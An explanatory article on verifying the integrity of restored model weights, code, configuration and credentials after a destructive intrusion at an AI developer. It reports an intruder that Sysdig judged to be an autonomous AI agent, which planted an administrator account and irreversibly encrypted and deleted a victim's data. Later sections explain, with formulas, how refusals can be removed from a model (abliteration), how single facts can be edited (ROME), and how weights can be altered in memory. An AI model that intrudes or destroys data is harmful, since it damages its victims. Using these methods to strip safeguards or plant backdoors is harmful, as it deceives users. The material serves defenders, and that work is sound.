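# Verifying the integrity of restored model checkpoints and code after a destructive intrusion

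## What does an AI developer have to trust when it restores its systems?

After a destructive intrusion, in which an intruder wipes, deletes or encrypts files, an AI developer has to rebuild its system from copies of the model, the data and code that produced it, and the software that runs it. Backups are usually enough after an ordinary failure such as a dead disk, but they may not be after an intrusion, because the intruder may have had access to them too, perhaps for months, and may have changed some of them before destroying the originals. So besides checking that a copy loads and runs, the developer needs reason to believe that nobody changed it without authorisation, a property that security engineers call integrity.

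A restored AI model is harder to check than most software. An engineer can compare two versions of a program line by line and see what changed. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers learned in training, and no one can yet reliably predict that behaviour by reading them. An altered model can also behave like the original in everyday use.

### What comes back from the copies

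Here, "artifact" means any stored product of AI development. A full restoration involves at least the eight items below. Credentials are an odd fit, but they are restored with everything else unless someone excludes them.

| Item | What it is | Why a change or a leak matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model does | Whoever changes them changes the model, and reading them does not expose the change |
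| Optimizer state | Extra numbers needed to resume training; the common Adam method keeps two running averages for every weight | Without it a run cannot pick up where it stopped; wrong values push later training off course |
| Datasets | The text, images or other examples used for training and testing | Every model trained on altered data learns from the alteration |
| Tokenizer | The rules that cut text into numbered pieces before the model processes it | Swapping two numbers changes the model's input while the weights stay the same |
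| Configuration | Settings such as layer sizes, prompt templates and default instructions | A new default instruction can change behaviour with no change to the weights |
| Training code | The programs that prepare data, run training and save the results | It shapes every later model, and usually runs with wide access to the other items |
| Container images | Bundles of system files, libraries and programs that a machine starts as one unit | One altered image can start on hundreds of machines |
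| Credentials | Passwords, access tokens and private keys | Whoever copied them can log in to the rebuilt system |

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training, and it usually includes both the weights and the optimizer state. Losing the optimizer state matters little for a finished model that only answers users, but a training run that stopped halfway may not resume smoothly without it.

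The developer aims to restore model weights as an exact copy of the original, but it has to replace credentials such as passwords. An intruder can steal a password without changing it, so a restored password that matches the original may still be compromised.

The items also depend on one another. A set of weights is produced from specific code, data and often an earlier checkpoint, and the record of these origins is called its provenance. If the training code was compromised in March, the checkpoints it saved that month are in doubt too, even if nobody touched them afterwards. A team can trace these dependencies only if it knows what it has. In a list of security controls for model weights, the research organisation RAND recommends a central inventory of production models, along with regular backups and integrity checks using hashes and signatures (both explained below).

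### Loud damage and quiet changes

An attack that destroys data can also alter it. The NCCoE, a cybersecurity centre within the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of data destruction by malware that modifies and deletes a user's data with no offer to recover it. NIST Special Publication 1800-25A treats ransomware as one variant of a wider class, the data integrity attack. The other variants it describes are less noticeable: an extra account in the login system, a changed payroll entry, and an unsafe software update.

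An intruder can give itself lasting access and destroy data in the same session. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, describes such a case. The intruder, which Sysdig judged to be an AI agent working without a human at the keyboard, first added its own administrator account to the database behind a company's configuration server. It then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items, deleted the original table and its history table, and later deleted whole databases. It had generated the encryption key at random and neither stored nor sent it, so paying the ransom could not have brought the data back.

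The victim's staff would notice a missing database within minutes, but they could easily miss one extra row in a table of accounts. The intruder also deleted the history table along with the database, and that table is where staff would naturally look for earlier tampering with a setting.

Logs record who logged in, from where, and which files they opened or overwrote, but they often sit on the same systems that the intruder wipes. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint guidance from several government agencies, recommends backup storage in which nobody can change an object once it is written, especially for log data. Without storage like this, a developer learns very little from finding no trace of tampering after a wipe, because the wipe removed the records where traces would have appeared.

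An intruder who wanted a developer to use an altered checkpoint could plant it among the backups and delete the current one, so that the developer's recovery team would restore the altered copy. No public case of this is known, but the access it requires is not unusual. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual summary of investigations by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that ransomware groups now routinely target backup systems and delete backup objects from cloud storage. An intruder who can delete a backup may also be able to overwrite it.

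### Dwell time and the exposure window

Which copies are in doubt depends on when they were made and when the intruder had access. Dwell time is the time from an intruder's first access to the victim's discovery of the intrusion. The exposure window is longer because it runs until the intruder's access is confirmed to have ended, and discovery alone doesn't end it. Suppose, for example, that a developer makes a backup every four weeks and keeps 90 days of logs on a separate server, which survives the attack.

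| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Backup |
| 10 January | The intruder logs in with a stolen token; the exposure window opens |
| 1 February | Backup |
| 11 February | Date of the oldest log entry still in existence on 12 May |
| 12 May | The intruder wipes the training cluster and the staff notice; dwell time 122 days |
| 15 May | Responders confirm that they have closed the last way in; exposure window 125 days |

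The intruder had already been inside for three weeks when the 1 February backup was made. The surviving logs begin on 11 February and show the intruder active that day, so investigators who rely on them could easily mistake the 1 February backup for a clean one. The last copy from before the intrusion is dated 4 January, and restoring it means losing about eighteen weeks of work. The developer therefore has a strong temptation to settle on a late starting date for the intrusion, and the evidence that would correct the mistake has expired.

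The 122 days is the median dwell time Kutscher gives for Mandiant's espionage cases of 2025. Across all Mandiant's investigations that year, the median was 14 days, up from 11. Intruders using one family of malware for network appliances stayed for nearly 400 days, and Kutscher notes that victims with the usual 90 days of logs can't see how they got in. These figures come from Mandiant's cases across more than 16 industries, not from AI developers in particular. Criminals who wipe or encrypt systems for money tend to move fast, so a two-week window is a fair first guess for them, but it would be too short for a state-backed intruder who spent months stealing research before wiping the systems.

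The intruder may also have got its access from someone who broke in earlier. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise, often by a group that specialises in breaking in and passing the access on. The window then starts at the first group's break-in. This usually adds almost no time, since the median time between break-in and hand-over had fallen to 22 seconds by 2025, but a developer has to check its own case.

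### Three questions about every copy

Much confusion about restored artifacts comes from running together three questions that need different evidence.

A developer can check whether a restored artifact is the same as it was by comparing it with something recorded earlier. A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that in practice changes whenever the file changes. A signature is a value that someone computes with a private key over a list of files and their hashes. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who vouched for the list. If a trustworthy earlier hash exists, a computer can check even a huge checkpoint against it without anyone having to understand the model.

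A matching hash does not show that a file was sound when the hash was recorded. In the timeline above, suppose that on 20 January the intruder edited the training code so that the next model would misbehave whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input (a model backdoor). The checkpoint saved on 30 January would carry the backdoor, the developer's own systems would hash and sign it as usual, and every later comparison would succeed. A file can also be unsound without an intrusion. For example, a dataset downloaded from the public web may already have been bad when it arrived. Evidence of soundness has to come from other sources, such as provenance records, tests of behaviour or a repeat of the training.

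Even when restored weights are unchanged and sound, what is restored with them may be unsafe. The container image around them may include an implant, meaning code, an account or a setting that an intruder left behind to get back in or to act later. An image from before the intrusion that nobody tampered with may still contain the unpatched flaw through which the intruder entered. The restore may also bring back old credentials.

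If a copy matches a record made before the exposure window opened, and the intruder could not reach that record, then the copy is unchanged and this intruder cannot have corrupted it. This is why old copies are so valuable. The artifact could still be unsound for other reasons, though, and restoring the old files may also have brought back the old flaw.

### The two integrity checks in NIST's framework

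The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024), a catalogue of outcomes for organisations of every kind, includes six outcomes for carrying out a recovery plan, two of which concern integrity. The organisation verifies the integrity of backups and other restoration assets before using them (RC.RP-03). It then verifies the integrity of the restored assets, brings systems and services back, and confirms that they are operating normally (RC.RP-05).

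For the check before use, Cloudaware's *RC.RP-03* page, a vendor's copy of the framework entry, gives the examples of indicators of compromise (known traces of an intrusion), file corruption and other integrity issues. For the check afterwards, Cloudaware's *RC.RP-05* page adds that the organisation should confirm, before production use, that it has dealt with the root cause of the incident. Checking twice is sensible because a clean copy can be damaged or altered on its way from storage to a machine that the intruder still controls, and some faults only appear once the restored parts run together.

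Both outcomes cover fairly well whether restored files match the originals and whether anything malicious came with them. They are less helpful for judging whether the files themselves are sound, at least for models, where an indicator of compromise may not exist. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft applying the framework to AI, partly fills this gap. It recommends testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning (deliberate corruption of what a model learns from) or drift, and checking restored models and training data for "residual poisoning" before declaring normal operation. It also warns that recovery may require anything from simply restoring data to returning to older versions or completely retraining the model.

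However, the draft puts its advice on poisoned backups and residual poisoning in the column on AI that organisations use for cyber defence. In the column on securing AI systems themselves, the entry for RC.RP-05 reads only "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." These entries also don't explain how to test a checkpoint for poisoning, which is the hard part. The text may change in the next draft. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarises the comments gathered for that draft in January 2026.

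### How much has happened in public

As of November 2026, there appears to be no public account of an AI developer restoring weights after a wiper or ransomware attack, though such a recovery may well have happened without publicity. The procedures for it rest on general incident response and laboratory research, with no published case to show how well they work together.

The closest thing to a precedent is an attack of July 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the operator of the database attack described above returned to the same entry server with ransomware built for AI systems. Its default list of about 180 file types includes checkpoints, common weight formats and training datasets, which make up a good part of the inventory above. The program also deletes itself after running. However, Sysdig disclosed a single session, named no victim and did not publish the number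 of files encrypted (The Hacker News, 2026), so the evidence establishes only a live attempt. The server may also have been a decoy set up to watch attackers. Clark's first report mentions text "planted" for the intruder to find and a file written "inside the jail", although Clark never calls the server a decoy.

Clark also estimates that rebuilding one fine-tuned company model costs between $75,000 and $500,000 in computing and labour. That is a security vendor's figure for a fairly modest kind of model, and training a leading model from scratch costs far more. The report's opening claim that encrypted models cannot be restored is too strong, as its later discussion of backups shows. Its more useful point is that the developer has to repeat any training, fine-tuning and data work done since the last clean copy, which can amount to weeks or months of work.

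The better-documented AI cases of 2026 involved no mass destruction. Intruders took credentials from the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, which rebuilt the affected machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. The AI infrastructure company Fireworks suffered two breaches in October, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). In the first, criminals stole secrets and billing records. In the second, they came in through an outside cloud provider, reached development machines and accessed datasets.

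Only one of these cases involved a confirmed change to a model in service. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) reports that an intruder replaced a model the company was serving with a copy that had most refusals removed, and that the copy answered requests for about 53 hours. The notice gives no date for the intruder's first access, so the intruder may have had access for longer than that.

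## How can restoring from backup bring the intruder back?

An intruder can get back into a restored network in two ways. In a reinfection, the developer's backups contain an implant, and restoring them reactivates it. In a re-entry, the backups may be clean, but the intruder comes in again from outside, through a flaw that nobody fixed or with a password that nobody changed. Victims experience the two in much the same way, and news reports often don't distinguish them. They need different repairs, because better backups don't stop a re-entry and a patch (an update that closes a flaw) doesn't remove a reinstalled implant.

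In most of the public cases, the intruder got back in rather than being restored from a copy. Only one case below is a confirmed reinfection from the victims' own copies, which were exported settings rather than ordinary backups.

### Implants inside system images

A system image is a copy of everything on a machine's disk, including the operating system, programs, settings and accounts. Staff like images because restoring one returns the machine to its state when the image was made. If an intruder had by then set a program to run at every start-up, the restored machine will run it too.

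Staff can scan an image for malware before restoring it, but scanners are best at finding programs already seen elsewhere. BRICKSTORM, malware for network appliances whose users stayed inside victims' systems for nearly 400 days, is hard for them to recognize. Mandiant found that intruders often changed its name, and sometimes its working functions, to match the appliance it was on. No two victims' recovered samples used the same control domain, so a list of domains from one break-in would not have helped detect the next.

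Other implants sit underneath the machines that staff restore. A physical server in a data centre usually runs many virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, under a control program called a hypervisor. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the executive edition of the findings that Kutscher summarised, describes intruders who install backdoors and extra virtual machines on the hypervisor, where they routinely survive an ordinary clean-up and a reboot. A developer could restore every virtual machine from a clean copy and still leave the intruder in control of the server beneath them. From there the intruder can also copy a login server's virtual disk and take the password database from it. This theft would not appear in the login server's own logs, because the intruder never logged in to it.

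This is evidence that implants can survive a clean-up, but it doesn't show a backup bringing one back. However, an image taken while an implant was on the disk contains the implant, so restoring that image would restore the implant.

### The Barracuda email gateways

The confirmed reinfections involved the Barracuda Email Security Gateway, a device that filters an organisation's incoming mail. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) dates the first attacks to October 2022. Barracuda announced the flaw on 23 May 2023, three days after releasing a patch. Mandiant attributed the campaign to UNC4841, its name for an espionage group with suspected links to China.

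A patch was not enough for devices that the group already controlled. On 31 May, Barracuda recommended that customers replace compromised devices whatever their patch level, and it repeated the advice on 6 June (Barracuda, 2023). The group already had a new implant, DEPTHCHARGE, which Mandiant first saw on 30 May, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks* (2023). The group quickly installed it on selected devices once the replacement advice was public.

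*MAR-10454006-r1.v2 SUBMARINE Backdoor*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the same implant under the name SUBMARINE. It places the implant in a database on the gateway and reports that its instructions were found in a file called "config.snapshot". An organisation that replaces a gateway commonly exports the settings from the old device and loads them into the new one to avoid re-entering them. The exported settings included the implant, so customers unknowingly infected their clean new devices. Mandiant and Barracuda saw this happen and notified the victims, according to The Record's *Chinese hackers accused of using Barracuda bug against federal, local US agencies*.

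TechTarget reports that the group installed DEPTHCHARGE on about 2.64% of the gateways it compromised. It had compromised about 5% of gateways worldwide, so only about one device in 760 had DEPTHCHARGE. However, the group chose those devices carefully, and most belonged to governments and technology companies. A leading AI developer resembles these targets more than it resembles the average Barracuda customer.

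The advice to replace the hardware was sound, but some observers misread the reason for it. In June 2023, before the settings route was public, Rapid7 (2023) took the advice to imply malware so deep in the device that wiping it would not remove the intruder. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but an organisation that acted on it might have focused on the hardware and then loaded the old settings without checking them.

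An AI developer's settings are at least as varied, including access rules, start-up scripts and instructions for launching training jobs. Some of these are small programs. If the *JADEPUFFER* victim had backed up its configuration database after the intruder added an administrator account, restoring that backup would have brought back the account and let the intruder log in again.

### Passwords and tokens that still work

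The Barracuda intruders could also return without malware. TechTarget reports that in several cases they found unencrypted passwords in emails stored on the gateways and used them to log in to victims' webmail on the first attempt. Those passwords would still work after a victim replaced the gateway, unless the victim also changed them.

Intruders can keep some kinds of access even after passwords are changed. Many services issue a token, a string of characters that lets a program or browser connect without entering the password again. Mandiant warns that long-lived tokens often keep working after the user logs out. It has also seen intruders exploit badly configured login systems to issue their own certificates (digital identity documents) and create administrator accounts. These let them bypass password changes and multi-factor authentication.

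An intruder with a stolen GitHub token that still works and allows changes could edit the restored training code without touching the developer's own machines. In one 2025 case, Mandiant found malware called QUIETVAULT using an AI tool already on the victim's machine to help find tokens for GitHub, where developers store code, and NPM, where they share software packages.

Restoring a login server from backup can undo a password change. Suppose staff reset every password on Monday, then restore the server on Wednesday from last month's image. The server will accept last month's passwords again, including the stolen ones, and reject the new ones. Any account that staff deleted on Monday will also return. The developer should therefore issue new credentials after rebuilding the login system, even if it already did so to get the intruder out.

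### The way in, left open

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted by Binary Defense, describes an organisation that paid a little under £6.5 million in ransom and recovered its files with the attackers' decryption program, but made no effort to find out how they had got in. Less than two weeks later, the same attacker used the same method to encrypt the network again, and the organisation paid a second ransom. The story was in the press by early February 2021, according to Cyware's *A company paid millions to get their data back* (2021).

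The intruder got back in, which the NCSC blames on a way in that had not been fixed, rather than on an infected file. The victim had not restored from a backup. The evidence is also fairly thin, since the NCSC does not name the victim and introduces the case as something it had "heard of".

The *JADEPUFFER* operator also got back in through the server used for the first entry, though if that server was a decoy, its owner may have left it open on purpose.

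Fixing the old flaw is necessary, but a determined group may find another. In December 2023, UNC4841 attacked a limited number of Barracuda gateways through a different flaw, in a free software library that the gateway's virus scanner used to read spreadsheets. Barracuda reports that the group then installed new variants of two of its earlier programs. The company sent a fix to its own devices on 21 December, but a corrected version of the library did not appear until 29 December. Anyone who rebuilt a system with the library's latest official release during that week would have installed the flaw too.

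Surveys make repeat attacks look common, but they rarely show why the attacks happened. The insurer Hiscox found that 27% of small and medium-sized UK businesses that paid a ransom were attacked again, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Hiscox warns ransomware hits UK SMEs more than once* (2026). Hiscox also found that 27% of all small and medium-sized UK businesses had faced ransomware within 12 months, so those that paid may have faced only the usual risk again. The second attacker may also have been a different one, so the figure doesn't show how often a recovery let an intruder back in. Surveys by companies that sell insurance or backup products need this kind of check because alarming figures help sell those products.

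### How long clean copies last

Suppose a developer backs up its systems every day and keeps each copy for 30 days. An intruder breaks in, waits 40 days and then wipes the network. The oldest surviving copy dates from the tenth day of the intrusion, so every copy the developer holds may contain an implant. Backing up more often would not help, since hourly backups would only give the developer about 720 suspect copies instead of about 30.

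More generally, suppose a developer makes a backup every *b* days, keeps each one for *R* days, and notices an intruder *D* days after the break-in. If *R* is less than *D*, no backup from before the break-in survives. If *R* is at least *D* + *b*, at least one certainly does, unless the intruder has destroyed it. The extra *b* is needed because the last clean backup may have been made up to *b* days before the break-in.

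The table applies this to daily backups, using Mandiant's figures for 2025 and the example above. Each entry shows whether a copy from before the break-in still exists.

| Time inside before discovery | Copies kept 30 days | Copies kept 90 days | Copies kept 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all cases) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40 days (the example above) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 122 days (median, espionage cases) | No | No | Yes |
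| 393 days (average, BRICKSTORM cases) | No | No | No |

The medians understate the problem a little, because about half of all cases last longer than the median. If every espionage victim had kept its backups for exactly 122 days, roughly half would still have had no clean copy. The first organisations whose Barracuda gateways were compromised, in October 2022, would have needed more than 200 days of backups by the time of the announcement in May 2023.

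Automatic deletion can also remove the last good copy after the developer has discovered the attack. If the developer keeps copies for 30 days and finds an intruder who has been inside for 28 days, the schedule will delete the last clean copy within two days. Stopping the deletion schedule is therefore one of the first jobs in a recovery, though it's easy to forget when the main systems are down.

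Keeping every daily copy for more than a year would be expensive, but keeping one copy a month for 15 months would still leave a copy from before a 393-day intrusion. Restoring a monthly copy could lose up to a month more work than restoring a daily one. A finished model avoids this extra loss because its weights no longer change, so a copy made on the day of release stays current. Longer retention doesn't help with a checkpoint first saved while the intruder was inside, because there is no earlier copy.

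File dates are a poor guide to when the intruder arrived. Mandiant has found intruders disguising when they changed a file, so a program that appears to be two years old may date from last week.

### Rebuild the systems, restore the data

The usual remedy is to install operating systems and programs afresh from trusted sources and set up a new login system, so the developer doesn't need a clean system image. The developer restores from backup only what it cannot get anywhere else, such as its private model checkpoints.

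Staff have to rebuild systems away from the old network, where machines that nobody has cleaned yet could infect the rebuilt ones. As a defence against a "reinfection loop", Mandiant recommends a separate recovery environment where staff can clean, check and prepare restored systems before putting them back into service. The developer should set up this environment before an attack, because intruders now target the backup servers and management tools that a hurried recovery would depend on.

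The login system comes first because every machine that relies on it will let in anyone it accepts. Mandiant advises organisations to plan for losing it completely, and to keep offline or unchangeable copies of both the login system and the backup catalogue, the index that records which backup holds which files. Without the catalogue, a developer may have all its data but be unable to find any of it. The arithmetic above also applies to offline copies of the login system, since a copy made during the intrusion may include the intruder's accounts. Mandiant also advises against letting hypervisors and backup servers use the company's ordinary login system, so that one stolen administrator account does not give access to everything.

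For an AI developer, the division looks roughly like this:

| Item | Usual treatment | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems and container images | Build again from trusted sources | The newest official version may have an unfixed flaw |
| Credentials | Issue new ones and cancel the old | Staff overlook a token for an outside service |
| Configuration | Enter again, or review every line before loading | An export contains a program as well as settings |
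| Training code | Restore the readable source, review it and build it again | The intruder edited the source itself |
| Weights, optimizer state and tokenizer | Restore and compare with an earlier record | The only record dates from the exposure window |
| Datasets | Restore and compare with an earlier record | The data was already bad when it was recorded |

"Restore only data" is a good rule, but it depends on a clear distinction between data and programs. The Barracuda settings looked like data but contained a program. AI files can present the same problem, because some checkpoint formats can hold code that runs when a machine loads the file, and some datasets come with their own scripts. Checkpoints and datasets should therefore go into the isolated environment first, as a suspect program would.

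Staff can still copy the files they need from a suspect system image by attaching it to a clean machine as an ordinary disk, without starting the operating system inside it. An implant that depends on that system starting up will not run, but the copied files need checking like any others.

A full rebuild takes longer than restoring images, and an idle training cluster is expensive. A developer that is confident about the date of the break-in, and has images from before it that the intruder could not reach, can reasonably restore those images and then patch them. Without that confidence, the time saved may not be worth the risk of having to repeat the whole recovery.

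### Clean files on compromised hardware

Even a complete reinstallation leaves some software in place. Replacing the contents of the disk doesn't normally change firmware, which is software stored on a machine's chips and circuit boards, or the software on the small extra computers inside a modern server. One of these computers, the baseboard management controller, lets staff run the server remotely, even when its main system is off. Another, the data processing unit, handles network traffic and other background work.

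Intruders try to survive even a thorough reset. Larsen, who also worked on the Barracuda investigation, summarises a Mandiant report on a China-linked group that tried to make its malware persist through factory resets and software upgrades on Ivanti VPN devices, which give staff remote access to a network. The report's title uses the word "attempts", so the case is better evidence that intruders want to survive a reset than that they have managed it.

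In October 2026 the hardware-security company Eclypsium showed how such access could affect an AI model. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, its researchers altered a model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia computing platform while the model was in use. In one test, the change greatly raised the probability the model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers said users would not notice it.

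The attack usually works only if the attacker is already on a network that reaches the management controller or the data processing unit, and someone has switched off certain security settings. Nvidia replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how people configure and use them. Two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN called it credible. One of them, the hardware security instructor Joe FitzPatrick, considered the attack fundamentally the same as others that read and write a machine's memory directly.

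Nvidia and FitzPatrick are probably right that the method is not new, but it matters for recovery because it never changes the weights on disk. A developer could restore a clean checkpoint, confirm that its hash matches a trustworthy record, and load it, yet a minute later users could be getting answers from a different model. Restarting the model would bring back the correct weights, but an intruder who still controlled the processing unit or the controller could alter them again.

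Eclypsium changed a running model but did not test whether an intruder's access would survive a wipe and rebuild. There appears to be no public case of anyone using the method against an AI developer. But the starting conditions are realistic for an intruder who has already taken over a training cluster, and in the summer of 2026 the security researcher HD Moore disclosed several flaws in management controllers that could provide a way in.

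So the rebuild has to include the hardware. On each server it intends to reuse, the developer should reinstall the firmware from the manufacturer's copy, including the firmware of the management controller and the data processing unit. It should also change the passwords on both devices and confirm that the memory protections are on. The management controllers should be on a separate network that only a few well-protected workstations can reach, as Mandiant recommends for the controls of virtual machines. If staff cannot establish what is running on a management controller or data processing unit, replacing the server is safer. A developer that rents its servers usually cannot inspect them at this level, so it has to ask the cloud provider to do the work and rely on the provider's account of the result.

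## What could an intruder have changed in a checkpoint?

An intruder who could write to a developer's stored checkpoints may have added code that runs when a machine loads one, or changed the weights so that the model behaves differently. Added code mainly threatens the developer's machines, and a safer file format removes most of that risk. No file format can stop an intruder from changing the weights, though, and those changes affect everyone who uses the model.

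### Why loading a checkpoint can run a program

Many checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loading program carries out in order. One kind of instruction names a function on the machine, and another calls that function with values from the file. A normal checkpoint uses these instructions to rebuild its tables of weights, but an intruder can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands.

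The commands run during loading, before anyone has inspected the weights, and they have the same permissions as the loading program. On a training cluster, these usually include permission to read datasets and write new checkpoints. The rest of the file can be the genuine checkpoint, so the model may load and work normally. Staff should therefore compare a restored file with its recorded hash before they open it.

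The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, leaves out the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each table of weights by name, with its number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers, which the loading program only has to copy into memory. The file cannot name or call a function. An intruder could still exploit a bug in the loading program, but would have to find one first, whereas pickle runs commands by design.

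The safetensors format protects a developer only if the loading program accepts no other. Some programs load a pickle file if they can't find a safetensors file, so an intruder could delete the safetensors file and leave a malicious pickle file. Most loading programs have a setting that turns this fallback off.

Pickle has also persisted longer in training checkpoints than in finished models. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, uses pickle in its ordinary save function. Many teams save weights as safetensors but use that function for the optimizer state, random-number state and training settings. A team that has moved its released models to safetensors may therefore still run pickle instructions whenever it resumes training.

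### The restricted loading mode

PyTorch's restricted loading mode, a setting called "weights_only", refuses any function outside a short list needed to rebuild weights. For years, the standard advice was to use it when opening a checkpoint from an untrusted source. In April 2025 the PyTorch project disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a specially made file run commands even with the restricted mode on. It affected versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6, released that January, fixed the flaw and made the restricted mode the default.

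Developers who keep their software up to date have little to fear from this flaw, but restoring an old system can bring it back. Suppose a developer restores a container image from late 2024 because it predates the break-in. The image is clean, but its old version of PyTorch could let a tampered checkpoint run commands despite the restriction. Old training code may also have the restriction switched off, because many programmers disabled it when the default changed and some older checkpoints stopped loading.

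A developer that has to keep a pickle checkpoint can load it once on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and then erase the machine. This removes any code but keeps every weight, including any an intruder changed. The new file also has a different hash, so staff can no longer check it directly against the hash recorded for the original.

### Code that travels with the weights

A checkpoint usually comes as a folder of several files, and a safe weights file doesn't make the others safe.

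| File | Can it run code? |
|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format | Yes, when a program loads it without effective restrictions |
| Weights in safetensors format | No |
| Optimizer state | Usually yes, because most teams save it with pickle |
| Custom model code | Yes, with the full permissions of the loading program |
| Configuration | Not by itself, but it can name the custom code to load |
| Chat template | Yes, in a small language that the loading program should confine |

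New models often have parts that standard libraries don't yet support, so their makers put custom Python files in the model folder, and the configuration points to them. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code". A developer with an unusual private design may have that setting on in every script it uses. An intruder could then run code by editing one of those files, without having to exploit pickle.

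Chat templates are easier to overlook. They turn a conversation into the single piece of text that a language model receives, and mark where each turn begins. Most are written in Jinja, a small programming language with conditions and loops, so the program that loads a template should stop it from reaching the rest of the machine. The Python library llama-cpp-python failed to do this until 2024, when its developers fixed a flaw (CVE-2024-34359) that let the template inside a model file run commands.

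Even a properly confined template can do harm, because it controls the model's input. An intruder could make the template insert a hidden instruction whenever the user's message includes a certain phrase. The result would look much like a model backdoor, although every weight would be unchanged. A template is short and readable, so a person can review it in minutes or compare it with an earlier version, but staff need to know where it is. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

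### Removing a model's refusals

Changes to the weights themselves cannot be found by reading the checkpoint. The best-known change of this kind in language models is abliteration, which makes a model stop refusing harmful requests.

At every layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Researchers found in 2024 that in many open chat models, a single direction in the space of these lists largely controls whether the model refuses a request. To find it, a person runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the lists for each set at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction *r*.

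The person then edits the weights so that no layer can write anything along *r*. If a layer would have produced the output *y*, the edited layer produces *y* − (*r* · *y*)*r*, which is *y* with its refusal part removed. For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and *y* is (3, 4), the edited layer produces (0, 4). Real models use thousands of numbers per layer, and the edit leaves all other directions unchanged, so an abliterated model usually keeps most of its abilities.

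An intruder doesn't need to understand how abliteration works to use it. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. A free tool called Heretic automates the work with two lines of instructions from the user and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the reporters that the job once required a senior data scientist but can now be done with a laptop costing about $400. If the model is openly published, the intruder can download an already altered copy. If it is private, the intruder would need to read the developer's weights, edit them and write them back.

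### The Prime Intellect case

At 01:24 UTC on 8 November 2026, an intruder at Prime Intellect, which sells access to open models, replaced the weights in one deployment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with publicly available abliterated weights. The replacement answered requests until 06:35 UTC on 10 November, 53 hours and 11 minutes later. The intruder did not change the chat template, the tokenizer or the serving configuration.

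Prime Intellect later tested the substitute. Its scores were unaffected on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and on τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules. However, its results were very different on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test | Prompts | Refusals, original model | Refusals, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
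| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

A developer that tested a restored model only for ability could easily have approved the swapped model described in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), but ten harmful requests would almost certainly have exposed it. Faisal writes that the swap was invisible to every capability test, though the company's notice supports a narrower claim, since it covers two benchmarks and gives no scores for either.

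It isn't clear from the notice how anyone detected the swap, how the intruder got in, or how many requests the substitute answered. According to Faisal, the swap became public after OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to companies such as Prime Intellect, emailed affected customers and one of them posted the email. In the email, OpenRouter blamed "an attacker with administrative access". Traffic began moving back to the original model at 05:38 UTC on 10 November, about an hour before the substitute stopped answering. The endpoint has served no requests since 03:07 UTC on 13 November, after the company took the cluster out of service.

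Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder recorded any prompts or answers, or had access beyond that one cluster. It bases this on a fairly thorough search. The company recovered every version of the intruder's proxy (a program that passes requests along), examined the disks and memory of every machine involved, and has records of what the intruder's sessions ran. But this is the company's own account, and as of 23 November the investigation was still open and the notice did not appear to have been updated.

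Prime Intellect keeps no log of requests, which protects customers' privacy but leaves it with no stored answers to review. As part of the clean-up, it therefore advised customers who relied on the model's refusals to check their own outputs from those days.

This case was easier to repair because DeepSeek publishes the original weights, so Prime Intellect could get a clean copy from outside its own systems and compare files. A developer whose private model had been replaced would have only its own backups and records to compare against.

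### Changing a single fact

An intruder can also change a single fact that a language model has learned, using a method such as ROME (rank-one model editing), published in 2022. ROME relies on the finding that certain middle layers work rather like a lookup table. When the model reads a name such as "Eiffel Tower", one of these layers receives a list of numbers *k* that represents the name and multiplies it by a table of weights *W* to produce a list *v* that carries facts about the tower. The intruder finds a new list *v*\* that would make the model place the tower in Rome, then changes *W* so that *k* produces *v*\*.

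In a simplified form, the edit is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying this by *k* gives *Wk* + *v*\* − *Wk*, which is the intended *v*\*. Multiplying it by the list for an unrelated name gives almost the same result as before, if that list points in a very different direction from *k*. The model then answers questions about the Eiffel Tower wrongly but answers most other questions as before.

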